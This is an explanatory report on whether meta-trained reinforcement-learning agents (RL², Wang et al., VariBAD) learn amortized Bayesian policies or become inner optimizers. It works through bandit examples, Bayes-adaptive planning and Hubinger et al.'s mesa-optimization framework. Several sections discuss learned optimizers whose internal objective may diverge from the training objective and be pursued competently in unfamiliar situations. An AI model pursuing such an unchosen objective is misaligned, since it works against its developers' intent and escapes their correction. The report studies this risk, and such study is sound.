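# Meta-trained agents: amortized Bayesian policies or inner optimizers?

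## What meta-trained agents are and what counts as an inner optimizer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, its environment returns a number (the reward) that scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets high scores more often. An agent usually learns a single task this way and needs an enormous amount of practice. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) spreads the practice over a family of related tasks, so that the agent can learn a new task from that family in a few tries. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot. Pots and spices are in different places in every kitchen. A robot that started from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous, but one that had practised in many kitchens could adapt quickly.

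The meta-trained agents in this report are neural networks with memory. Their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after training, but the agents still improve at a new task as they work on it. Researchers disagree about what such a network has learned to do. One view is that it tracks which task it probably faces and has a learned response for each state of that knowledge. Another is that it has itself become an optimizer, possibly with an objective that no programmer chose. Some hold that the answer depends on what "optimization" means.

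### The training set-up

Two groups described nearly the same method in November 2016: Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. The simplest task in both papers is a bandit, a slot machine with several arms. In a simple version with two arms, each pull pays 1 or nothing, and each arm has its own fixed chance of paying, which the player does not know. The player has to try both arms long enough to tell which is probably better, without wasting too many pulls on the worse one.

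Wang and colleagues trained a network on this game as follows:

1. Draw a new machine by picking each arm's chance of paying at random between 0 and 1.
2. Clear the network's memory.
3. Let the network make 100 pulls. Before each one it receives as input the arm it last pulled, the reward that followed and the number of the pull. It updates its hidden state, the internal activations that it carries from one step to the next, and outputs a probability for each arm.
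4. Let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjust the weights so that total reward goes up, then return to step 1.

After 20,000 machines, Wang and colleagues switched off step 4 and gave the network 300 new machines, so only its hidden state could change. The network still learned which arm was better, and it lost less to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies. It did not match the Gittins index, the optimal method for this kind of problem. (These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how a typical run performs.) When only the reward was removed from the input, performance fell to chance. The fixed weights therefore don't encode which arm is better on a given machine; the network has to infer that from its own pulls and store it in the hidden state.

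Duan and colleagues extended the scheme to tasks that the agent attempts several times. They call the whole encounter with one task a trial, and each attempt within it an episode. (Wang and colleagues use "episode" for the whole encounter.) The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins, and training maximizes reward over the whole trial. In one test, each trial uses a maze with a hidden target, and neither changes between episodes. The best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones, which requires remembering the first.

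On bandits, Duan and colleagues' network did about as well as the classical methods. With 5 arms and 100 pulls it earned 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player, it caught up. The architecture could therefore represent the better strategy, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning algorithm that set the weights.

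Two processes in this set-up are called learning. Beck and colleagues distinguish the outer loop, which changes the weights slowly across many tasks, from the inner loop, which adapts to one task as experience comes in. In these agents the inner loop runs entirely in the hidden state. Wang and colleagues describe it as "a second, quite separate RL procedure". Nobody designed this procedure, and it is still an open question what kind of procedure it is.

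### Belief and what the agent has to remember

A task is partially observable when the agent cannot see everything relevant to its choice. In the bandit, the two payout chances are hidden. Beck and colleagues treat meta-RL in general as a special case of partial observability, in which the task's identity is hidden. Such an agent cannot choose well from the latest observation alone, because its best action depends in principle on everything that has happened since the trial began.

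Each pull of a two-armed bandit has four possible results (left or right, win or loss), so ten pulls can unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, a little over a million. Almost all the differences between these histories are irrelevant. The player learns the same thing about the left arm from a win followed by a loss as from a loss followed by a win. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the player only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each arm. After ten pulls, these four counts have only 286 possible combinations.

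The four counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of past observations that keeps everything needed to predict or act well. The full list of pulls is also sufficient, but it includes a lot of unnecessary information. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only the information it needs to be sufficient.

The player can use the counts to work out a belief, a probability distribution over the machines it might be facing. If every payout chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, then after *s* wins and *f* losses on an arm, the probability that its next pull pays is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). Three wins in four pulls give 4/6, and an untried arm gives 1/2.

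The belief holds more than these best guesses, because it also records how firm they are. Say the left arm has paid twice in four pulls and the right arm is untried, so that both stand at 1/2. With one pull left it makes no difference which arm the player takes. With two pulls left it does:

- Right first: if it pays, the estimate for the right arm rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it; if not, the player moves to the left arm at 1/2. The expected total is 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2), or about 1.083.
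- Left first: a win lifts the estimate for the left arm only to 4/7, because four earlier pulls already weigh on it. After a loss the player moves to the right arm at 1/2. The expected total is about 1.036.

The untried arm is the better choice because the player learns more from pulling it. A policy that acts on its belief and takes into account the value of what it will learn from its actions is called Bayes-adaptive. It is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the best expected result when tasks come from a given prior distribution, here the one in which all payout chances are equally likely. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the idea with a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the track is, even though this makes for a slower start.

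For two arms and two pulls, the calculation can be done by hand. For most tasks it is infeasible, and *Reinforcement Learning* calls the exact computation of the belief and the best policy "wildly intractable". The alternative is to amortize it, which means doing most of the computing during training so that a learned mapping can produce the answer with little computation at run time. A sailor who looks up high water in a printed tide table likewise relies on a calculation done in advance. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to meta-trained agents. In its analysis, a successfully trained network carries out the Bayesian update through its ordinary step-by-step operation, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

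Mikulik and colleagues give this picture a compact form. With the weights fixed, the network amounts to two functions:

*s*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)  and  *y*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest input, *s*ₜ the hidden state and *y*ₜ the output, such as the probabilities of pulling each arm. A perfect Bayesian bandit player has the same form. Its *g* adds one to the right count, and its *f* turns the counts into a choice of arm. The equations don't specify how much computation *f* does. It could be something like a lookup, or a calculation like the one just done for two pulls.

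### What makes something an optimizer

The rival account takes its vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019), a paper on AI safety. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning algorithm qualifies because it searches possible plans for ones that do well. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, also qualifies because it searches possible settings of the weights. An image classifier generally doesn't qualify, because although training has optimized it to make few errors, it doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture.

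Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. In their example, a bottle cap very reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing, by going through possible shapes and keeping one that worked. The example comes from Filan's post *bottle caps aren't optimisers*, and Filan gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. In a later review of the post, Filan describes the worldview behind it as one in which agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. On this view, good results alone never show that a system is an optimizer.

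The training process that selects a network's weights is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is normally the expected reward. If the trained network itself performs a search of the kind defined above, it is a second optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer or inner optimizer. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, so it means below instead of above.) The term describes the algorithm that the network as a whole runs, not a separate agent inside it.

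A mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, the criterion it uses in its own search. Programmers don't write this criterion. Training finds one that produces good scores, so it may differ from the base objective in situations that training never covered. The behavioral objective is the goal that a system appears to pursue, judged from outside. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. Everything has a behavioral objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, which has no mesa-objective because it isn't an optimizer.

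An example from the paper helps distinguish the behavioral objective from the mesa-objective. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the red objects. Its behavioral objective then appears to be reaching red things. The network may evaluate possible routes by whether they end at something red, in which case redness is part of its mesa-objective. Alternatively, training may have given it a simple tendency to turn toward red, in which case it has no mesa-objective. An observer who sees only the agent's path may be unable to tell which explanation is correct.

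Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. This, along with the difficulty of interpreting a network's internals, makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one. They are also unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for their main concern, a system that pushes the world in a coherent but unsafe direction.

### The question

Hubinger and colleagues considered the work of Wang and of Duan the closest existing meta-learning research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. They described Wang and colleagues as claiming to have built a network that "implements its own optimization procedure". Wang and colleagues had written of a reinforcement learning procedure, which is not the same as an optimization procedure under the 2019 definition. For example, adding one to a count of wins is learning, but it doesn't involve considering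 candidates or scoring them.

Other descriptions also don't clearly separate amortized Bayesian policies from inner optimizers. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) presents the same trained network as both a free-standing reinforcement learning algorithm and an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) describes task-level amortization as learning "an optimizer or inference model". We can't tell from either label what happens inside the network between one pull and the next.

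Two networks could play the bandit identically, both keeping the four counts in their hidden state. The first uses a fixed mapping from the counts directly to an arm. The second considers the possible pulls at every step, estimates the total reward that would follow from each, and takes the arm with the highest estimate. Only the second is a mesa-optimizer. Both track beliefs, so finding a belief in the hidden state would not show which kind a network is. The adaptation itself could also involve search, if a network held several candidate strategies for the current task and kept whichever scored best. The dispute is therefore whether a network that adapts with fixed weights does so by tracking a belief and giving a learned response to it, or by searching at run time for whatever scores high on an objective represented inside it.

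The answer matters for safety because, in a situation unlike its training, a network that searches can use its full competence to pursue an objective its programmers never chose. A network of precomputed responses can also fail in a new situation, but it has no inner objective to pursue.

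## The view that training produces an amortized Bayesian policy

Two networks can play the bandit identically, one using a fixed mapping from counts to an arm and the other weighing up the pulls at every step. On the Bayesian view, training should produce the first. Ortega and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They begin with a network that only predicts, because a predictor doesn't influence what it sees, which keeps the mathematics simple. They then add rewards, which introduce most of the difficulties.

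### Why the best predictor is a Bayesian one

A network can be trained to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, a program picks a coin whose chance of heads, θ, may be anything between 0 and 1, clears the network's memory, and tosses the coin several times. Before each toss, the network outputs a probability for heads. It is trained with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The network never receives θ as input.

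Ortega and colleagues ask which predictions make the average loss over all coins as small as possible. They work with whole sequences, but the argument is easier to follow for a single history:

1. Fix one history *h*, say heads, heads, tails. The network starts every sequence from the same memory state and receives only the tosses. It therefore gives the same prediction *q* whenever *h* occurs, whichever coin is in play.
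2. Some coins produce *h* more often than others. Among the training sequences that begin with *h*, the share that came from coin θ is *P*(θ) *P*(*h* | θ) / *P*(*h*). This is Bayes' rule for the posterior *P*(θ | *h*), the probability of θ given the history. Nobody has to apply the rule, because random sampling has already sorted the sequences in this way.
3. After *h*, side *x* therefore comes up with frequency *p*(*x*) = Σ *P*(θ | *h*) *P*(*x* | θ, *h*), where the sum runs over all coins. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive.
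4. The average loss after *h* is −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*), which equals −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) plus Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). The first part is the same for every network. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.
5. The total loss adds up the losses after all histories, each in proportion to how often the history occurs. A network that can set each prediction separately reaches the minimum only if it outputs the posterior predictive after every history that can occur.

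With a uniform prior, about 5,000 of 60,000 training sequences (1 in 12) begin with heads, heads, tails, and about 3,000 of those (1 in 20 of the total) continue with heads. The best prediction for heads on the next toss is therefore 3/5, which matches the formula (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) for two successes and one failure. A network that predicted the observed frequency, 2/3, would have an average loss of 0.683 on that toss instead of 0.673. The difference is small, but it recurs in every batch of training data, and gradient descent can reduce it.

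Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". The network only has to fit the frequencies in its data, which are already the ones a Bayesian would calculate. This turns a hard problem of probabilistic inference into curve fitting. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give a short version of the same proof in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* and stress that the optimum is unique, so no other predictor does as well on average.

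They also prove that a network without memory cannot in general reach this optimum, however large it is. The weight a Bayesian gives each coin depends on the whole history, so an optimal network's hidden state must hold a sufficient statistic.

The network may still store more than it needs. If it kept only the counts of heads and tails, its possible states would form a grid. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of ten tosses and found states in roughly this pattern. But a network can reach low loss without merging histories that have the same counts, and they note that training runs from different random starting weights can end with different sets of states.

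### From predictions to rewards

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. An agent that faces an unknown task can't plan in such a process, because it doesn't know these probabilities. Bayesian theory gets around this by making the agent's belief part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process:

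- Its state is a pair (*s*, *b*), in which *s* is the state of the task and *b* is the belief about which task it is. Researchers call the pair a hyperstate.
- The reward for action *a*, written *R*⁺(*s*, *b*, *a*), is the reward that the agent should expect on average, given *b*.
- The next state *s*′ and the actual reward arrive with the probabilities that *b* assigns to them, and Bayes' rule then turns *b* into a new belief *b*′.

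In this process the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, since its own uncertainty is now one of the things the state describes. The best policy follows from a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can come next. With *n* steps left and no discounting of later rewards, it reads

*V*ₙ(*s*, *b*) = max over *a* of [ *R*⁺(*s*, *b*, *a*) + E *V*ₙ₋₁(*s*′, *b*′) ],  with *V*₀ = 0.

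E is the average over the next states and rewards that *b* allows. The equation has no bonus term for information, so exploring is worthwhile only if a better-informed belief *b*′ leads to higher rewards in the remaining steps.

Beck and colleagues point out that meta-RL training maximizes the total reward in this process, provided that every episode of a trial counts toward the score. So, as in the log-loss argument for prediction, if training finds the policy with the highest average reward over the sampled tasks, that policy is Bayes-optimal for the distribution the tasks came from.

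A two-armed bandit game with two pulls is small enough to solve by hand, working backward from the last pull. The player knows that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.55. The other arm's probability is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

With one pull left, the player should take the arm with the higher estimate. The estimate for the unknown arm is 1/2 if the player hasn't tried it, 2/3 if it has paid once and 1/3 if it has failed once. The last pull is therefore worth 2/3 after a win on the unknown arm and 0.55 otherwise.

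With two pulls left, the choice is between:

- Known arm first: the pull is worth 0.55 and reveals nothing new, so the second is worth 0.55 as well. The total is 1.10.
- Unknown arm first: the pull is worth 0.5. Half the time it pays, and the second pull is then worth 2/3. Half the time it fails, and the player goes back to the known arm. The total is 0.5 + 0.5(2/3) + 0.5(0.55), or about 1.108.

The player should try the unknown arm even though the known arm is more likely to pay on this pull. With one pull left, the player should choose the known arm, because there won't be another chance to use what they learn.

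Agents with the same belief can follow quite different policies. Ortega and colleagues show this by training a network to imitate an expert who knows the task, instead of training it on reward. In the two-pull game, the expert would know the unknown arm's true chance of reward and would always pull the better arm. A network trained under log loss to predict the expert's choice learns to give each arm the probability that it is the better one. If the network then acts by drawing from these probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling, the standard strategy that Wang and colleagues used as a benchmark. It pulls the unknown arm first 45% of the time, and it would do the same with one pull left or a hundred. Its expected total reward is about 1.074, which is worse than never exploring. The expert has no need to explore, so the network can't learn from imitation when exploring is worthwhile. Such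 an agent predicts the expert's actions optimally, but it is not Bayes-optimal for reward.

### Doing the look-ahead in advance

The calculation for the two-pull game used only the prior and the rules, so a programmer could do it before the game begins and give the player three instructions: start with the unknown arm, stay with it if it succeeds, and switch if it fails. A player who follows these instructions gets the full 1.108 without considering any alternatives.

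The stored result can be a general rule rather than a list of cases. Suppose the known arm's chance of paying, *c*, varied from game to game and was displayed on the machine. Solving the same equations for a general *c* shows that the unknown arm is the better first choice whenever *c* is below 5/9, so comparing *c* with 5/9 is enough to choose the first pull in every such game. A network can fit a rule like this from examples and apply it to values of *c* that did not appear in those examples.

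Most longer games are impractical to solve exactly because, as Duff (2002) explains in the doctoral thesis *Optimal learning*, the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent plans ahead. Bandits are an exception, according to Duff and Barto in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, since Gittins indices give the optimal strategy with fairly little computation. Duff's thesis keeps the Bayesian model but approximates the optimal strategy, using functions whose parameters are tuned on simulated experience.

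Duff compares this process to "compiling" an optimal learning strategy, which can then be "loaded" into an agent. A compiler translates a program into machine code once, and the code then runs without the compiler. Similarly, the computationally intensive calculation over hyperstates happens offline, and the agent then uses the result to adapt online. One of Duff's methods uses gradients to improve learning strategies represented as small automata, which have a limited number of internal states and chance transitions between them. Meta-RL trains recurrent networks in much the same way, though they are far larger than these automata.

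The word "amortized" comes from research on probabilistic reasoning. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used it for algorithms that do much of their computing up front so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to people. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat all the work when given the same query again. People don't seem to work like that. A viewer may struggle for some time to make out a dalmatian in a picture of black and white blotches, but will recognize it at once the next time.

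To test this, Gershman and Goodman told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked how likely particular officers were to defect. One question contained a simpler one as a step. People's answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28) when the simpler one came first, but not significantly correlated when it came afterwards. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the simpler one.

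Gershman and Goodman's subjects reused conclusions they had already worked out. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, the source Ortega and colleagues cite for the term, likewise describe learning from past inferences to speed up future ones. But in meta-training there may never have been an explicit inference to reuse. The training algorithm plays many thousands of two-pull games and shifts the weights toward responses that earn slightly more than others. If this goes on long enough, the network ends up with the responses that the Bellman equation would have given, although the algorithm never solved it.

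### VariBAD, an agent with a built-in belief

In the agents of Wang and of Duan, any belief is implicit. One network reads the history and outputs an action, and nothing in its design separates what it thinks the task is from what it does about it. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, built an agent in which the two are separate. It has three parts:

- The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, *m*, that describes the task. The distribution consists of a mean and a spread for each number, and it serves as the agent's belief.
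- The decoder takes a sample of *m* and predicts the states and rewards of the whole trial, including the part that is still to come.
- The policy takes the current state and the encoder's distribution, and it chooses the action.

The encoder and decoder learn together from prediction errors, and nobody specifies what *m* should represent. The decoder has to predict the future as well as the past, so the encoder must extract from the history whatever helps predict parts of the task the agent hasn't visited yet. A second term in the training objective penalizes changes in the distribution from one step to the next, so the belief changes only as far as new evidence justifies. The policy learns separately, from reward. After training, Zintgraf and colleagues discard the decoder, and the agent acts at each step by a single pass through the encoder and policy, without planning.

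The VariBAD paper tested its agent on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and -0.1 for each step elsewhere, and each episode ends after 15 steps, when the agent returns to the start. The Bayes-optimal strategy sweeps through the cells that could still contain the goal. It finds the goal in the first episode and from the second onward does as well as a player who knew the location from the start. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks like this one, picks one possible cell at random, walks straight there and then picks another. It often revisits cells and takes six episodes to reach that level. VariBAD reached it by the third episode, averaged over 20 training runs.

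The decoder also lets researchers read the agent's belief, even though the agent doesn't use it to act. In the grid, the predicted chance of reward fell to zero for each cell the agent had visited and found empty. When the agent reached the goal, the spread of the distribution dropped close to zero.

VariBAD is the clearest example of the Bayesian view. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that VariBAD's policy is an ordinary network, unlike the policy in RL² (Duan and colleagues' method), and that the agent adapts to a new task only through changes in the encoder's distribution. In VariBAD, at least, adaptation is therefore inference by design. VariBAD also shows that an agent can explore near-optimally using a belief and a learned response to it, without searching when it acts.

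The implications for RL² are less certain. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that VariBAD becomes RL² if one removes the decoder and its training objective. On simulated robots that had to work out, for instance, whether to run forward or backward, both methods adapted within a single episode, while three other methods did not. However, RL² learned more slowly and scored lower on one of the tasks. These results are compatible with RL² having an implicit belief, but a different mechanism could also produce similar scores.

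There is reason to expect the implicit version to be messier, because RL² trains its hidden state only through the policy's training signal. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) explains that designers keep this signal out of a separate encoder because it would bias the description of the task toward whatever helps the current policy in the short term. The RL² hidden state has to keep what matters for reward but can drop the rest. Beck and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which can ignore the decorations on the wall even though a full posterior over kitchens would include them. An RL² agent could therefore be Bayes-optimal without holding a complete belief about its task. Separating the belief has a drawback too, since an encoder that learns to predict everything may spend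 capacity on details that never affect a decision.

### What the theorem assumes

Ortega and colleagues' proof assumes that the network reaches the minimum of the training objective, which they call "a very strong assumption". Genewein and colleagues split this assumption into two conditions: some setting of the weights must produce the Bayes-optimal outputs, and training must find that setting. A third condition is that new tasks after training must come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

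The first condition is that the network has enough capacity, and how much it needs depends on how far it can simplify its histories. For coin flips, it only needs to track the number of heads and the number of tails. If the exact order of flips mattered, the number of histories to distinguish would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, and no network of realistic size could handle each one correctly.

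Convergence is the more serious problem in practice. Even for prediction, the guarantee applies only to the average loss. A history that occurs once in a million sequences contributes almost nothing to that average, so the network's output after it may be far from the Bayesian answer even when the average loss is close to optimal.

Training an agent to maximize reward poses further obstacles. A predictor sees the same coin tosses whatever it outputs and learns the right answer after each one, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. The agent's actions also determine which situations it meets, so a poor policy produces poor training data. Ortega and colleagues note that the ideal training data would come from the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. Their algorithm therefore learns the value of each action under the current policy while gradually improving that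 policy. It starts with random actions and slowly shifts toward those with the highest estimated values, so that it tries the alternatives before settling on a strategy.

Training can go wrong in the two-pull game if a network learns that the known arm pays more often before it learns how to respond when the unknown arm pays. Such a network earns 0.5 + 0.55, or 1.05, if it tries the unknown arm first and then returns to the known one regardless of the result, but 1.10 if it stays with the known arm. Training will therefore push it away from exploring, and once it stops exploring, it gets no more data from which to learn the right response. Beck and colleagues describe the same trap for the kitchen robot, which can learn to cook only after it has found the ingredients but has no incentive to look for them until it can cook.

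Noise makes the problem worse, because the best strategy earns only about 0.008 more per game than staying with the known arm, while the total from a single game typically varies by about 0.7 either way. Each strategy would have to play around 60,000 games before the difference was twice its standard error. Duan and colleagues' 50-arm network caught up with the Gittins player only when it learned by imitation, which suggests that the problem arises in practice.

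The last condition is easy to overlook because "optimal" sounds absolute. If the training program draws payout chances uniformly, the network acquires a uniform prior, whether or not that suits the machines it is later used on. The theorem guarantees nothing if the true task lies outside the prior.

### What the view concludes

On this view, what looks like learning in a meta-trained agent is inference. Faced with a new bandit, the agent works out which bandit it has and uses a response it already has for that case, rather than inventing a strategy. Ortega and colleagues do describe a search through the space of possible algorithms for one that suits the given class of tasks, but they place it in training, before the agent meets a new task.

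On the Bayesian reading, the last reward is evidence. A payout gives information about the arm, just as a head gives information about a coin, and the network can use it without representing reward as a goal. Wang and colleagues' network fell to chance without the reward input, which might suggest an agent trying to raise its score, but the loss of evidence could also explain the result.

The argument also applies to systems that no one set out to meta-train. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that learns from an endless stream of data. Because the agent has a finite number of memory states, at least one must recur again and again. Each return to that state in effect starts a new sequence, with the condition of the data source at that moment serving as the task. An ordinary learner could thus become a meta-learner without anyone intending it. They warn that its designers could not easily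 control what it learned this way, and they list the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

In Ortega and colleagues' reward-trained agent, a network estimates the future reward for each action, and a fixed formula favors the action with the highest estimate. The estimates come from a learned mapping and involve no look-ahead, so the agent fits the description of an amortized policy. But it also compares options by a score, and whether that counts as optimizing depends on how strictly one defines the word.

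A larger gap is that the theorem does not show the policy is amortized. Ortega and colleagues write that meta-trained systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model, and their proof is likewise about outputs. The training objective does not distinguish a network that works through the Bellman equation before every pull from one that has stored the answers. The case for stored answers therefore has to rest on limits on computation. The network gets a fixed and fairly small amount of computation per step, and in most tasks a full look-ahead would need vastly more. This argument is strong for long games with many possible tasks but weak for short ones. In the two-pull game, the whole look-ahead takes a handful of additions and multiplications, which even a small network could redo each time.

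## The view that training produces an inner optimizer

A network that repeated the look-ahead before every pull would be an inner optimizer. The case for expecting such networks starts with how the method's inventors described it. Wang and colleagues called the procedure that runs in the hidden state a full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm, which balances exploring against exploiting and improves the agent's policy as rewards come in. Duan and colleagues wrote that the trained agent "also acts as the learning algorithm".

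The inner procedure can be very different from the outer one. Wang and colleagues point out that it can have its own effective learning rate and way of exploring, and that it is suited to the family of tasks the network was trained on. They trained some networks on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always add up to 1, so a loss on the left arm is evidence that the right arm is better. Standard Thompson sampling and UCB aren't designed to use this link.

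Duan and colleagues also tested their agents on randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes per problem, the network scored 156.2 on average, against 150.2 for the best of six hand-designed methods. With 100 episodes, it scored 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed method scored 1,973.9. Each problem has 140 unknown quantities, too many to estimate in 10 episodes. Duan and colleagues think their network did well on the short problems because it stopped exploring sooner, which no programmer had instructed it to do.

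Hubinger and colleagues had these claims in mind when they called this line of work the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In a footnote, they cited Duan's paper as demonstrating that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They also discussed TreeQN, an agent whose designers built in a search over a tree of predicted states, and suggested that a sufficiently expressive network might learn a similar search by itself. But they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and their main reasons were theoretical.

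### The argument from diverse tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Guaranteeing a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from the base optimizer during training or from the trained network at run time.

A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training can find them and the network doesn't need to search. For Go, chess and shogi, the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like that search. They attributed the difference to the greater variety of situations in these games. Training has to find heuristics that work in whatever situation comes up, while a network that searches only has to find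 a good action for the current one.

They turn this into a simple model, in which training settles on the amount of run-time optimization

*x*\* = arg max over *x* of [ (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* ]

"Arg max" means the value of *x* that makes the bracket largest. The terms are:

- *N* is the number of different task instances, each of which is assumed to need a completely distinct policy.
- *P* is the number of bits that training supplies in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
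- *x* is the number of bits that the network supplies for itself at run time.
- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that goes into building a network capable of *x* bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it doesn't depend on *N*, because a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment.
- (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* is each instance's share of what is left, which goes into tuning stored responses.

The network can use all of *x* on the instance it faces, so *x* isn't divided by *N*. But *f*(*x*) can't exceed *P*, and *x* can't exceed what the network's run-time computation allows.

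The model doesn't specify *f*. Suppose, for example, that *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 100, and that run-time computation is not a constraint. One more bit of search adds 1 to the total and subtracts about 2*x*/*N*, so the total peaks at *x* = *N*/2. Since *x*² can't exceed 100, the best value of *x* rises with *N* only until *N* = 20, where it reaches 10.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Stored bits per instance | Total per instance | Total if *x* = 0 |
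|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With a single task, search is barely worthwhile. With 20 tasks, it doubles the total, and all of the training effort goes into building it. A different *f* would move the crossover, but for any smooth *f*, an extra bit of search increases the total as long as it uses fewer than *N* additional bits of training effort.

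Hubinger and colleagues find the same pattern in evolution. Plants rely on simple responses that natural selection tuned over a wide range of conditions. Humans can work out what to do in conditions their ancestors never met. They also pursue their own goals and may decide not to have children, although evolution selected them for reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy that wouldn't survive intense scrutiny, but they also count it, to some extent, as proof that this can happen.

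A second argument is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. A general method for finding a path through any maze takes much less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training could produce a general maze-solver even when the agent trains on only one maze.

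Meta-trained agents fit the diversity model less well than they seem to. Two-armed bandits vary endlessly, but one rule for choosing an arm from the four counts works for all of them. A Bayes-adaptive policy is therefore a single policy for the whole family, and training doesn't have to divide its effort among the bandits. Hubinger and colleagues concede that *N* is somewhat vague, since it depends on how finely one divides an environment into instances.

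The model also includes run-time bits without specifying how the network gets them. A network that has seen the left arm give a reward nine times out of ten can rule out many policies just by keeping count. Diversity is therefore a good reason to expect adaptation at run time, but a weaker reason to expect search. The argument for search is stronger for a game like chess, where the whole position is visible. There is no hidden task to infer, so any bits gained at run time must come from computing.

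### Pressures toward stored responses

Hubinger and colleagues also list reasons why training might not produce a search. One is that developers of many models use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, so it is generally better for training to do most of the optimizing and leave behind a network of highly tuned heuristics. A penalty on run time also favors working out the heuristics in advance. Hubinger and colleagues even speculate that the smallest or the shallowest logical circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

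Memory counts on the other side. A recurrent network can store intermediate results and carry on with a calculation at the next step, which softens the time limit. Every agent of Wang's and Duan's type has such a memory. (The 2019 paper calls memory that lasts across episodes "completely hypothetical", although Duan's agents already kept theirs across the episodes of a trial.)

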